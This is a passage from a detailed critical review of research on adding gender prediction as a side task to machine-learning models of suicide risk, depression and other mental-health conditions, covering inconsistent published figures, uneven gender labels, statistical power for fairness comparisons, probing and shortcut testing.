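With the false positive rate fixed at 10%, the full network had a recall of 0.559 for suicide attempts. In the test fold, this corresponds to identifying about 135 of 242 people who had attempted suicide and wrongly flagging about 96 of 964 controls. Benton and colleagues report that adding gender prediction raised recall for suicide attempts, anxiety, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, PTSD and the presence of any condition. They do not list depression, eating disorders or panic disorder among the gains. They show the comparison in a bar chart without numbers, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

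Joint training helped the network predict mental-health conditions but made it worse at predicting gender. The researchers doubt that a shortage of gender labels explains this, because joint training helped most with the conditions that had the fewest examples. They think it more likely that the signs of anxiety resemble those of depression much more than they resemble the signs of being male. Learning to tell conditions apart would then do little to help the network predict gender. They also suggest that the inferred genders used for matching added noise, although they don't explain how this would affect a task trained on hand-checked labels.

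A network can apply different rules to women's and men's writing only if it can tell them apart, so poor gender prediction limits one way the side task could help. Benton and colleagues did not measure how much gender information the shared layer held with and without the gender task, so it's unclear whether the task changed the layer's features much.

### Figures that disagree

The published AUCs for bipolar disorder conflict. In the text of both versions, the AUC is 0.723 for the multitask network and 0.752 for logistic regression, but in the table the two are reversed. The table is probably right, because the text presents the numbers as an example of multitask learning doing better. The thesis has the same mismatch.

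The revised paper and the thesis, but not the first version, also contain the claim that all four main tasks did best with the full set of side tasks. This is wrong for depression, where the network scored 0.772 without the gender task and 0.769 with it. The difference is too small to show that the gender task made depression prediction worse, but it does not support the idea that the task helped.

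The revised paper gives the AUC for suicide attempts as 0.848 in the text and 0.835 in the ablation table. Benton and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the figures come from separate training runs of the same network, retraining alone can change AUC by 0.013, more than six times the apparent effect of gender.

The abstract of the first version promises better prediction "across the board". By AUC, however, the single-task network was the best model for schizophrenia.

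### Who had a gender label

All versions of the paper report 1,101 users whose gender was checked by hand, but the table in the first version lists 788 women and 248 men, a total of 1,036. The other 65 may be people whose gender the annotators could not determine, or who were neither women nor men. Benton and colleagues do not explain the difference or say what evidence the annotators used.

The revised table breaks the labels down by condition, and the thesis reproduces it unchanged. The last two columns below are calculated from that table's counts.

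| Group | Users | Labelled women | Labelled men | Women's share of labels | Share of users with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 1,208 | 532 | 186 | 74% | 59% |
| Anxiety | 2,407 | 184 | 47 | 80% | 10% |
| Depression | 1,400 | 158 | 54 | 75% | 15% |
| Eating disorder | 749 | 85 | 6 | 93% | 12% |
| Schizophrenia | 349 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 2% |
| Panic disorder | 263 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 8% |
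| Bipolar disorder | 234 | 39 | 10 | 80% | 21% |
| PTSD | 191 | 26 | 8 | 76% | 18% |
| Controls | 4,820 | – | – | – | – |

The row for controls has dashes in place of gender counts, which could mean that no control had a gender label or that nobody counted the labels. There were 718 labelled attempters and 231 labelled people with anxiety, and only 45 users in the whole dataset belonged to both groups, so at least 718 + 231 − 45 = 904 of the 1,101 labelled users were cases. That leaves at most 197 labels for the 4,820 controls, enough for about 4% of them. At least 82% of the gender labels therefore came from people with a condition, and about two thirds came from attempters.

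The network therefore learned how writing differs between women and men who had attempted suicide, but learned little or nothing about how it differs between healthy women and men. If the differences are not the same in both groups, the network's gender features will be less reliable for controls, the group in which false alarms occur. For example, if the network misclassifies a healthy man's writing as a woman's, it may apply the wrong standard to him, and no gender label in training would correct the error.

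The uneven labels could also improve the suicide prediction by helping to separate attempters from controls, whatever their gender. Early in training, the gender output gives everyone a probability of about 0.5 of being a woman. Leaving out the task's weight, the gradient's gender term is then about −0.5v for a woman and +0.5v for a man. Because 74% of the labelled attempters are women, the average over attempters is about −0.24v. Training therefore pushes the attempters' features, on average, in the direction v, but does not push those of the unlabelled controls this way. The effect fades once the gender output reflects that most labelled users are women, but by then it may have altered the shared layer.

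It could also do harm if the suicide layers learned to treat the direction v as a sign of risk, because they would then give higher scores to healthy women and lower scores to men at risk. Errors on the main task should make this less likely, because the controls include many women.

Benton and colleagues did not test for either effect. Researchers could use Caruana's shuffling test to separate both effects from the benefit of learning gender, if they shuffled the gender labels only among the labelled users. The same users would still have labels, and the share labelled as women would not change.

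The results give some reason to doubt that the gender task helps by teaching the network how women and men with a given condition write. If it did, the gain should be larger for conditions with more gender labels. People who had attempted suicide supplied 718 of the labels, but AUC for suicide attempts rose by only 0.002. The clear gain was for anxiety, which had 231 labels.

Women were 93% of the labelled users with an eating disorder, a much higher share than among the attempters. Matching each original collection by gender doesn't guarantee that the pooled controls have the same gender ratio as each condition, so gender should be more useful for predicting eating disorders than for most other tasks. It is also puzzling, then, that eating disorders are not listed among the conditions for which the gender task raised recall. The 93% figure is based on only 91 labelled users, however, and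 may not hold for the whole group.

### What the test set could reveal about men and women

Benton and colleagues report AUC and recall for each condition but do not break down any results by gender, so it is unclear whether the gender task helped both women and men.

The hand-checked labels would have allowed only a rough comparison. One fifth of the labelled attempters comes to about 37 men and 106 women. With recall near 0.56 in both groups, the standard error of the gap between them is

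√(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/37 + 1/106)) ≈ 0.095

A gap in recall between women and men has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.19, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A gap of 0.15, such as recall of 0.60 for women and 0.45 for men, would not be significant. A true gap of 0.19 would reach significance only about half the time, and a true gap would have to be about 0.26 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

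Detecting a drop in men's recall would also have been hard if the networks with and without the gender task were compared on the same men. Suppose adding the task makes the network miss some men it used to flag and flag no new ones. An exact test gives p = 0.06 if it misses five such men and p = 0.03 if it misses six. Men's recall could therefore fall by 13 percentage points without a significant result, since significance would require a fall of 16 points (six of 37 men).

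The overall figures would not show such a loss. If the gender task raised recall by 5 points for women and lowered it by 10 for men, recall among all labelled attempters would still rise by about 1 point.

The researchers could have used five-fold cross-validation to test on all 186 labelled men and 532 labelled women, which would have made a gap of about 0.08 detectable. Detecting a gap of 0.05 would still require roughly 510 men and 1,460 women who had attempted suicide.

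False positive rates are even harder to estimate. The whole dataset has at most 197 labelled controls, so a test fold would contain no more than about 39, and a 10% false positive rate would produce about four false alarms among women and men together. The hand-checked labels were therefore barely enough to test equal opportunity and not enough to test equalized odds. The inferred genders from the matching would have provided a much larger sample, but some of them would have been wrong.

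### "Improved Performance across Subgroups"

Mitchell later presented the experiment in a lecture as an example of using machine learning for inclusion. In the lecture slides, which Hoiem adapted for a university course, bias reduction means removing an unwanted signal from a model, while inclusion means adding a signal to improve performance, with attention to the groups for which the model works worst. One slide, titled "Improved Performance across Subgroups", shows recall at a 10% false positive rate.

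The subgroups in the paper's results are diagnoses. The chart that the slide draws on has one group of bars for each condition, and each bar pools women and men. A listener could easily take the subgroups to be genders, because the lecture is about fairness and the slide comes right after an explanation of how to compare results for women and men.

Mitchell's example of disaggregated evaluation compares face detection for women with face detection for men. To apply it to the Twitter network, researchers would have to compare how well the network predicts suicide attempts in women and in men.

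The claim has reasonable support if the subgroups are people with different diagnoses. For PTSD, which had only 191 cases, AUC was 0.667 with the single-task network, 0.770 with logistic regression and 0.786 with the multitask network. For panic disorder, with 263 cases, the figures were 0.631, 0.713 and 0.724. Benton and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to learning from more common conditions, such as anxiety and depression, that often occur alongside the rare ones, and not to gender.

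The chart on the slide also includes an unexplained note, "~120 at-risk individuals". The number is close to a tenth of the 1,208 attempters, so it may represent a ten-point gain in recall applied to all of them, although the test fold contained only about 242 of them.

Another slide gives the project's goal as a system that alerts clinicians when a suicide attempt is imminent. The Twitter experiment tested an easier task, because it used each user's entire Twitter history, which may include posts written after the attempt. Its labels recorded only that a person had declared an attempt at some point.

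Hoiem's earlier version of the lecture ended with the lesson that side tasks can improve prediction for under-represented groups. In the autumn 2025 version, Hoiem left out that lesson and the slides on multitask learning for inclusion, but kept the material on adversarial training. New slides on conflicts between ideas of fairness take up part of the lecture, so Hoiem may have cut the older material to make time for them.

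### The researchers' own cautions

The first version of the paper has no ethics section. It states that models detect conditions from text "often more accurately than by traditional diagnoses", a claim the researchers dropped from the revision. Both versions warn that the method is not accurate enough for clinical use without other evidence.

In the revised paper, Benton and colleagues warn that people could abuse such a model to single out individuals. To reduce the risk, they did not publish example posts or a list of the character sequences that influenced the predictions. They also caution that their matched data don't represent the general population. They present the results as a test of multitask learning in a clinical setting, not as a way to assess mental health on social media in general.

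In the test fold, which had about one attempter for every four controls, 58% of the people flagged would be attempters. If 1 in 200 people had attempted suicide and the error rates stayed the same, less than 3% of those flagged would be attempters.

In the thesis, Benton calls this chapter's work "the most ethically treacherous" of the project. The users had made their accounts public but probably did not expect to be studied. Because mental illness is stigmatized, the researchers did not share the users' data or identities with outsiders. They also withheld the trained models and the analysis of influential features, for fear that others would use them to stigmatize people.

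These are good reasons, but the decision makes this network's fairness harder to assess. Without the models or the individual predictions, outsiders cannot calculate its recall for women and men separately.

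## Later experiments that add gender to mental-health models

In the 2017 Twitter experiment, adding gender as a side task raised AUC by 0.002 for suicide attempts and by 0.027 for anxiety. Other researchers have since tried the idea on Reddit posts and speech recordings. None of them predicted suicide attempts, so their work doesn't directly replicate the original test. But four studies compared a mental-health model with and without a gender side task, which gives some idea of whether a similar gain occurs elsewhere.

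### Symptoms and gender on Reddit

In *A Computational Approach to Understand Mental Health from Reddit*, Lokala, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked whether detecting gender helps identify mental-health symptoms in people with heart disease. They collected posts and comments from Reddit forums on depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and PTSD, then kept those containing any of about 250 terms related to heart disease. This left 7,735 posts and 8,822 comments from about 5,400 users.

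A post is labeled as depression if it appeared in the depression forum, and the other three conditions are labeled the same way. The network classifies each post as one of the four. Because the data contain no control users, the results show only how well it distinguishes these conditions from each other and can't show how well it identifies people who are ill.

The researchers had no gender labels for these users, so they used a second model to predict them. They started from BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, and trained it to tell posts in the forum AskMen from posts in AskWomen. Men had written 92% of the AskMen posts and women 94% of the AskWomen posts. The model's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 86% on new posts from these forums and 79% on comments. A hand check of 300 items from the heart-disease data, covering both symptom and gender labels,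 gave a best F1 of 70%.

The side task therefore trained the network to reproduce another model's predictions. If that model classifies a woman's writing style as a man's, it will tend to mislabel all her posts, and more data from women like her will not correct the error. The labels also don't quite fit the task, because Lokala and colleagues wanted the gender of the person with symptoms, who may be a relative of the writer, but the labeling model was trained to predict the writer's gender.

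Lokala and colleagues compared the same pretrained model trained on symptoms alone and on symptoms and gender together, which isolates the effect of the gender task. They did this with BERT and with RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind.

| Model | Text | Symptom F1, single-task | Symptom F1, with gender task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Posts | 76.33 | 76.16 | −0.17 |
| BERT | Comments | 76.42 | 76.53 | +0.11 |
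| RoBERTa | Posts | 82.56 | 82.23 | −0.33 |
| RoBERTa | Comments | 80.68 | 82.47 | +1.79 |

The small gain reported for BERT on comments is probably a mistake. The published precision and recall for that model give an F1 of 76.02, which would make the change a loss of 0.40. The single-task scores in the same row also match BERT's scores for predicting gender from comments to two decimal places, so someone may have copied them into the wrong table.

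The only clear gain is for RoBERTa on comments. The test set has about 1,764 comments, so if F1 behaves roughly like accuracy, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The gain is then about two standard errors of the difference if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and more than four if the correlation is 0.9. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gain. However, Lokala and colleagues give no measure of variation between training runs, and the same model did slightly worse on posts.

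Their own network, GeM, scored higher than any of these, with an F1 of 84.73 on posts and 83.81 on comments. It has one RoBERTa encoder for symptoms, another for gender, and an attention layer that combines their outputs. The researchers further pretrained both encoders on posts from mental-health and gender forums. Before training, they used medical vocabularies to replace symptom words with a tag naming the condition, and replaced gendered words with a tag for man or woman.

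GeM's developers removed parts of the model one at a time to see what each contributed, and took the median of ten runs. F1 on posts fell to 80.00 without the tags, 81.67 without the attention layer and 83.68 without the extra pretraining. They never removed the gender task, so these results don't isolate its effect. Without the tags, GeM did worse than ordinary single-task RoBERTa, although it was still learning gender. The 2.14-point improvement in recall over RoBERTa reported in the abstract doesn't isolate the effect of the gender task either, because that RoBERTa model also predicted gender.

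### Depression in recorded speech

Three other studies added a gender task to models that assess depression from recordings. *Gender-aware Estimation of Depression Severity Level in a Multimodal Setting* (Qureshi, Dias and colleagues, 2021) used DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews with 102 men and 87 women. A human-controlled virtual interviewer asked the questions. The neural networks used seven streams of data, including voice, facial movements and the transcript, to estimate each person's score on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. In the multitask version, the layer that fed the depression estimate also fed a gender prediction.

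In *A Cross-Attention Layer coupled with Multimodal Fusion Methods for Recognizing Depression*, Ilias and Askounis (2024) used 116 interviews in Italian. Their network combined voice recordings with automatic transcripts to classify each person as depressed or not. The depressed and non-depressed groups had the same distribution of gender, age and education, so gender alone could not help identify cases.

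The most recent of the three, *A gender-emotion interaction multi-task network for depression recognition* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026), used 300 recordings of 84 people speaking German. The researchers counted anyone who scored above 14 on a depression questionnaire as depressed and assigned genders themselves from the recordings.

| Study | Measure | Without gender task | With gender task |
|---|---|---|---|
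| Qureshi and colleagues | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 24.12 | 20.56 |
| Ilias and Askounis | Accuracy | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| Xing and colleagues | Accuracy | 77.5% | 79.2% |

The gain Qureshi and colleagues found in the interviews looks large. Mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between estimated and true scores, fell by 15%. Its square root, a measure of typical error, fell from about 4.9 points to 4.5. Supplying gender as an input worked about as well, with a mean squared error of 20.06. The systematic review *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection* cites this work as further evidence that demographics matter in detecting mental disorders.

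But the test set has only 47 interviews. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, a mean squared error of 24 has a standard error of about 5. Even if the two networks' squared errors had a correlation of 0.9, the observed difference of 3.6 would be less than twice its standard error of about 2.2. The network without gender may also have had an unlucky training run, since it did slightly worse with all seven streams than with the transcript alone (24.12 against 23.82). Qureshi and colleagues say the test set contains no depression scores and don't make clear which interviews their results come from. If they used the 35 validation interviews, on which they had also chosen the networks' settings, the result is even less certain.

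Their transcript-only results are the most comparable to the Twitter experiment. Adding the gender task lowered mean squared error from 23.82 to 23.12 but raised mean absolute error from 3.78 to 3.87. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the task seems to have reduced a few large errors while making typical ones slightly worse.

Ilias and Askounis found a loss of only two or three of the 116 interviews. They split the data into five folds, repeated the experiment four times, and report standard deviations of 4.2 points without the gender task and 6.8 with it, both larger than the difference of 2.1. In their significance test, 0 means one model is clearly better and 0.5 means neither is. The comparison with the gender model scored between 0.3 and 0.4, which is weak evidence of harm. The single-task model was also the best of seven that combined voice and text in different ways, so its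 score was probably partly luck. The next best reached 93.2%, the same as the model with the gender task.

Xing and colleagues' gain of 1.7 points is about five of the 300 recordings, and they report no measure of uncertainty. In the same paper, a simpler single-task classifier with the same input features reached 79.5%, slightly more than the network with the gender task. Xing and colleagues also don't mention keeping all of a person's recordings in the same fold. If the same voices appear in training and testing, a network can score well partly by recognizing speakers, and learning gender could help it do so.

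Their full model, with emotion and gender as side tasks, reached 83.7%, compared with 79.5% for the model with emotion alone. The two models differ in more than their training labels, because the full model also passes features from the gender branch directly to the depression branch. The researchers tuned the side-task weights on validation data, whereas Ilias and Askounis set each one to 0.1. Each team therefore put more effort into the kind of model it ended up recommending.

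Xing and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a gender task helps with voice by giving the network a baseline, so that it can separate natural differences between men's and women's voices from signs of depression. Low pitch, for instance, is normal for most men but could be a warning sign in a woman. If this were the main benefit, the task should help more with voice than with text. In Qureshi and colleagues' data, however, it lowered mean squared error by 4% and 2% for the two sets of voice features and by 3% for the transcript.

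Research on emotion in speech also gives little support to the idea. In *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Multi-Task Learning and Dynamic Feature Fusion* (2025), adding gender as the only side task lowered accuracy on both test sets. The best model combined gender with speech transcription and speaker recognition, and the researchers attribute most of the improvement to transcription.

### Knowledge of gender or more text

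Models that add gender are often trained on more text as well. GeM had extra pretraining on posts from mental-health and gender forums. *EmpathBERT* (2021), a model of empathy and distress, combines the prediction of demographic attributes with further training on an outside collection of texts. If such a model improves, the cause may be the gender labels or just the extra training on relevant text.

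*Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (Hung, Lauscher and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. One of the researchers, Hovy, had worked on the Twitter network and had reported in 2015 that information about gender and age slightly improved the classification of customer reviews. The new experiment used the same reviews, from the website Trustpilot, but started from pretrained language models. Its main tasks were to predict a review's star rating (sentiment) and the type of business reviewed (topic), so its relevance to mental health is indirect.

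A model based on BERT first learned to fill in missing words in 200,000 reviews, half by women and half by men, while also predicting the writer's gender. The researchers then trained it on sentiment or topic without the gender task, so the gender task could help only through what the model kept from the earlier training. The later training could overwrite some of that, whereas the Twitter network's shared layer was frozen.

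The model set the balance between the two tasks in the first stage by itself. Each task's loss L entered the total as

½(e^(−η) L + η)

where η is a number that the network learns for each task. For a fixed L, this expression is lowest when e^(−η) = 1/L, so a task with twice the loss gets half the weight. This prevents the task with the larger loss from dominating just because of its scale.

The most important control was a model that learned to fill in missing words in the same reviews without gender labels. Any advantage over this model must come from the gender task. The original model covered 104 languages, so extra training might simply have improved its German or Danish. As a second control, the researchers repeated the experiment with models pretrained on a single language, which had less to gain from this. The table gives average F1 scores for reviews from Denmark, France, Germany,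 the UK and the US. The gender task came in two versions, one predicting gender from a summary of the whole review and the other from each missing word.

| First-stage training | Sentiment, multilingual | Topic, multilingual | Sentiment, single-language | Topic, single-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 61.4 | 68.5 | 62.8 |
| Reviews only | 68.0 | 62.2 | 68.7 | 63.0 |
| Reviews and gender, whole review | 68.1 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
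| Reviews and gender, missing words | 68.6 | 62.1 | 69.2 | 63.2 |

Without the controls, gender training appears to raise the multilingual model's sentiment score by as much as 1.6 points, but the reviews alone account for 1.0 of those points. For topic, the reviews account for the whole gain, and the gender task slightly lowers the score.

In the single-language models, training on reviews alone adds only 0.2 points for either task, which suggests that much of the earlier gain came from adapting the model to the language. The gender task still adds about half a point for sentiment, but Hung and colleagues found that this gain was not statistically significant, and most of it comes from one country. With the missing-word version, the gain over reviews alone is 1.9 points in France but averages only 0.15 points in the other four countries.

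A third control replaced the reviews in the first stage with gender-labeled social media posts. If the model were learning general differences between men's and women's language, those differences should still help with reviews. Scores fell after the change, and training with gender labels did not reduce the drop. On sentiment in the US and UK, the model trained with gender lost 1.0 points on average, and the one trained without it lost 0.8. On topic, the losses were 0.6 and 0.2.

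Hung and colleagues also ran a regression across all their experiments to see which choices predicted an improvement. From this and the raw scores, they wrote that gender training "generally leads to downstream gains", while age training does not. But they concluded overall that demographic knowledge has a negligible effect after controlling for language and type of text, which fits the tables better than the claim of gains from gender training.

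The models seem to have learned little about gender, so these results don't prove that knowledge of gender is useless. When the researchers later trained the multilingual models to predict gender on one set of reviews, average F1 was 63.5 after training on reviews alone and 63.3 or 63.7 after training with gender. Plots of the models' features also showed no clear separation between men and women. A gender task that barely changes the features is unlikely to help or harm much. This could also explain some of the small effects in the Reddit and speech experiments, which don't measure how much gender information their shared features contain with and without the task.

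The direct comparisons in those experiments used the same posts or recordings with and without the gender task, so extra text cannot explain the differences. The extra labels might explain them, but none of the four mental-health studies reports Caruana's test with shuffled labels.

### Average accuracy and results by gender

These experiments suggest that adding a gender task has little effect on the average accuracy of text models. Three of the four comparisons on Reddit show almost no change or a slight loss, and the result on interview transcripts depends on the error measure. With voice and video, accuracy improves in some experiments and worsens in others, and the datasets are small. Some conditions may still see a modest gain like the one for anxiety in 2017, but the later studies don't show which ones.

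The four mental-health studies provide even less information about fairness, because none reports how well its models detect depression or other symptoms in men and women separately. Lokala and colleagues give results for each gender, but only for how well GeM recognizes men and women.

Xing and colleagues conclude from the higher overall accuracy that the gender task "effectively mitigates gender bias", but overall accuracy can rise while accuracy for one gender falls. Qureshi and colleagues came closer to testing this, because they also built two networks with separate depression outputs for men and women. These networks can only be used when a new person's gender is known, so gender is not a side task in them. The published errors also combine the two outputs.

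The Reddit data would have allowed a fairly precise comparison of recall for men's and women's posts. The test set, a fifth of the posts, includes about 711 labeled as men's and 836 labeled as women's. With recall near 0.83, a gap of about 4 percentage points would be statistically significant. But wrong gender labels would hide part of any real gap. If a quarter of the labels in each group were wrong, a true gap of 8 points would look like 4. The data also contain no healthy controls, so even with perfect labels, researchers could not use them to test whether the gender task causes more false alarms among healthy men or women.

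In *Leveraging Linguistic Characteristics for Bipolar Disorder Recognition with Gender Differences*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied 231 women and 118 men on Twitter who said they had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. They used phrases typical of each gender as input features but did not train the model to predict gender. The model's precision was 0.95 for women and 0.88 for men. F1 was higher for women with every method they tried, and they attribute this gap to having fewer men in the data.

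*U-Fair* (2025) describes itself as the first work to use multitask learning to make depression detection fairer between genders. Its tasks are the eight questions of the PHQ-8, and gender affects how much weight each question gets in training. The network does not predict gender, so the results don't show how a gender side task would affect accuracy or fairness.

Only Hung and colleagues both isolate the effect of a gender task and report women's and men's scores separately, but their results cover only customer reviews. Compared with training on reviews alone, the whole-review version raised the multilingual model's average sentiment score by 0.2 points for women and lowered it by 0.2 for men. It lowered the topic score by 0.2 for women and 0.4 for men. The missing-word version raised women's scores by 0.1 on both tasks, left men's sentiment score unchanged and raised their topic score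 by 0.2.

These differences are tiny, and they may not come from a single model. Hung and colleagues refer to a "fine-tuning demographic setting", which suggests that they trained separate models on women's and men's reviews, then tested each on its own group. Results from separate models can't show whether shared features work better for women and worse for men.

The experiments here that predict gender all use only two labels. Lokala and colleagues say they had too little data on other genders, and Hung and colleagues acknowledge that two categories don't reflect the variety of gender identities. The effect of a gender side task on people outside those categories is therefore untested, even for average accuracy.

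## Experiments that measure, strengthen or remove gender information

None of the mental-health studies with a gender task measured how much the task changed the shared features, but researchers have measured and manipulated demographic information in other models of text, speech and medical images. These experiments do not test a gender side task, but they show how much gender information a network learns without one, and how accuracy and error rates change when training adds or removes demographic information.

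### How probes work

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute, such as gender, from a model's internal features. Researchers train the main model and then freeze its weights. They run texts by people of known gender through it, record the features from one layer, and train the probe on those features. If the probe then does better than guessing on texts it wasn't trained on, the layer contains gender information.

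Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, probed a network trained without gender labels. The network predicted whether a tweet had mentioned another user, using text from which the mentions had been deleted. The researchers balanced the data so that gender could not help with this task, but a probe still identified the writer's gender for 60.1% of tweets, compared with 50% for guessing. When they changed the data so that a different gender wrote most of the tweets in each class, the figure rose to 64.0%. A network of the same design trained only to predict gender reached 67.7%.

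These figures limit what a gender side task could add. In the balanced data, it could raise the probe's accuracy by about 8 points at most, and in the unbalanced data by about 4. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a scale for such comparisons. The floor is the score that simple inputs allow, the ceiling is the score that the full input allows, and the result is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

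On a scale from guessing (0%) to the gender-only network's performance (100%), Elazar and Goldberg's network had already reached 57% in balanced data and 79% in unbalanced data. The upper limit matters because a network's features can't contain more information about gender than the text does.

A side task may add even less gender information to a pretrained model. Elazar and Goldberg also probed DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emoji, and recovered gender with 67.2% accuracy. That is almost as good as their network trained directly on gender, although a network of DeepMoji's size might do better if trained to predict gender. The 2017 Twitter network used each user's whole history, which reveals more about gender than one tweet, so the lowest and highest accuracy to expect when recovering gender from it would both be different.

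### Gender in large language models

Chatbots may also infer a user's gender from a conversation. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) describes two tests of this, one that prompted a model to guess users' demographics and one that trained probes on every layer of two other models, Gemma and Llama. In one comparison, F1 for gender was 58.6, against 49.8 for always choosing the most common group. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) also reports probes at every layer, which the researchers trained on users' introductions and applied again after one, three and six more rounds of conversation.

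Probes can be less accurate for one gender. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents an interface that shows users what probes infer about them. In the user study, the probes' average accuracy on age, gender and education rose steadily for men as they chatted but improved little for women. The probes often got women's gender or education level wrong. This pattern may not hold in the broader sample the researchers planned to test. But if a network with a gender side task learned gender this unevenly, it would apply the wrong gender's rule to more women than men.

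A high probe score also doesn't prove that a language model represents who the user is. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that the input text alone largely explained some of the results. This weakens claims about what chatbots understand, but it matters less for side tasks, because gendered wording in the features can influence a risk score whether or not the model represents gender itself.

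Gender information that a probe finds in a model may not influence the model's score. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two ways, one with features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", and one without them. Language models tended to answer the first version in plainer, less formal language. Men's and women's names in the sign-off had no such effect, although a Llama model encoded the gender of the names in nearly the same place as the writing style, where a probe would have found it.

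Elazar and Goldberg concluded from their probes that text classifiers probably base decisions on demographic attributes. The names experiment is a reason to doubt that inference, and a study of medical images is a stronger one.

### Shortcut testing

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's unequal error rates depend on the demographic information in its features. They added a demographic prediction task to a medical network and varied its weight from strongly positive to strongly negative. Testing a gender side task would require a similar experiment, but they studied age and race and used no text.

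They call the use of an attribute a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. The definition allows for attributes that help diagnosis, such as age for diseases that become more common later in life. Their main example is effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs that is visible on chest X-rays. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a single-task network to detect effusion.
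2. Freeze its feature layers and train a probe to predict the patient's age. The smaller the probe's average error, the more age information the features contain.
3. Measure how error rates vary with age. Among patients with effusion, fit a logistic curve to the chance of being flagged at each age, which shows how recall changes. Do the same for patients without effusion to see how the false positive rate changes. The average slope of the two curves, ignoring signs, is called separation, and zero means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age.
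4. Add an age output to the network and multiply the gradient it sends to the shared layers by a chosen number: positive (a side task), zero or negative (adversarial training).
5. Repeat this for 25 different numbers, with five random starting points each, to produce 125 networks.
6. Measure age information, AUC and separation for every network.
7. Discard networks with an AUC below 0.8, then calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and separation. A negative correlation means that networks with more age information have less equal error rates, which is the sign of a shortcut.

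The single-task network had learned some information about age without being given age labels. The probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age. Separation was between 0.01 and 0.02 for effusion and two other X-ray labels. Brown and colleagues use the formula e^(10 × separation) to convert these values to performance differences of about 11% to 22% per decade of age.

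They then repeated the test on two altered versions of the training data. In the biased version, they removed many older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. In the balanced version, they made the ages of the two groups similar.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Mean AUC | Correlation between age error and separation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
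| Balanced | About 0 | 0.883 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 | < 0.001 |

The networks with positive weights most resemble a side task. In the original data, adding more age information than the single-task network already had did not noticeably change AUC. Removing age information seemed to make error rates slightly more equal but lowered AUC. In the biased data, removing age information roughly halved separation with only a small loss of AUC. An age side task therefore brought no clear gain in accuracy, and the risk to fairness depended on how closely age and disease were linked in the training data.

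The same experiment shows why probes can't establish whether a network uses the information they detect. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose probes predicted age with nearly the same error, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The average separation was 0.0016, or a 1.6% difference per decade, for the 24 networks trained on balanced data, and 0.0384, or 47%, for the 43 trained on biased data. Although the features contained similar amounts of age information, the networks trained on balanced data were almost perfectly fair by this measure and the others were far from it. For gender side tasks, this supports the earlier argument that matching controls by gender reduces the risk of a harmful shift in scores.

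In a test with race instead of gender, 123 networks predicted an enlarged heart from X-rays of patients who described themselves as Black or White. Networks that contained more race information, measured by the AUC of a probe, tended to have more unequal error rates (correlation 0.469). Some of the networks had more equal error rates than the single-task version and were just as accurate.

The last test used a skin-disease network and produced a less certain result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the features contained a lot of age information. Separation was 0.058 to 0.076, much higher than in the original X-ray networks, and the network missed more acne in older patients. But the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. They suggest other explanations, such as acne looking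 different in some patients or labels being less accurate for them.

That conclusion relies heavily on a significance threshold. The correlation of −0.224 in the original X-ray data counted as evidence of a shortcut, and the acne correlation differs from it by only about a third of the standard error of their difference, so the acne result is better read as inconclusive. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that the test detects shortcuts but doesn't measure how much harm they do.

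### What changes with text

The procedure does not require images. Researchers could multiply the gender gradient in a suicide-risk network by a range of positive and negative numbers, then compare recall and false positive rates for men and women. That would test a gender side task directly, but several things that worked in the X-ray study would be harder with text.

Brown and colleagues warn that shortcut testing can mislead when small groups make the fairness measure unreliable. They had 17,723 test X-rays in their original data, but the 2017 Twitter test fold had only a few dozen men with a gender label who had attempted suicide. Training 125 networks would average out the effect of random starting points, but every network would still be tested on the same few men.

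The test also needs networks that vary widely in how much demographic information they encode. In the X-ray study, gradient reversal could make age almost unpredictable. With text, Elazar and Goldberg found that some gender information remains after reversal, so a researcher would have to check that the gender gradient changed the probe's score.

Language also mixes signs of gender and illness in a way that X-rays may not. A network can lose information about a patient's age and still detect fluid around the lungs. But if depressed men often describe their distress with a phrase that few women use, that phrase signals both gender and depression. Removing gender information could then remove some of the evidence of depression in men, so recall for men might fall even if the original network had used no shortcut.

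Shortcut testing assumes the disease labels are correct. If they miss more ill men than ill women, errors can differ between the sexes at every gradient setting, and a weak correlation would be little evidence that the network is safe for men.

### Adversarial training

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) had nearly the opposite aim to the 2017 Twitter network, which Mitchell also helped develop. It trained one model to make accurate predictions and a second, the adversary, to infer each person's sex from those predictions. The first model was also trained to make the adversary fail.

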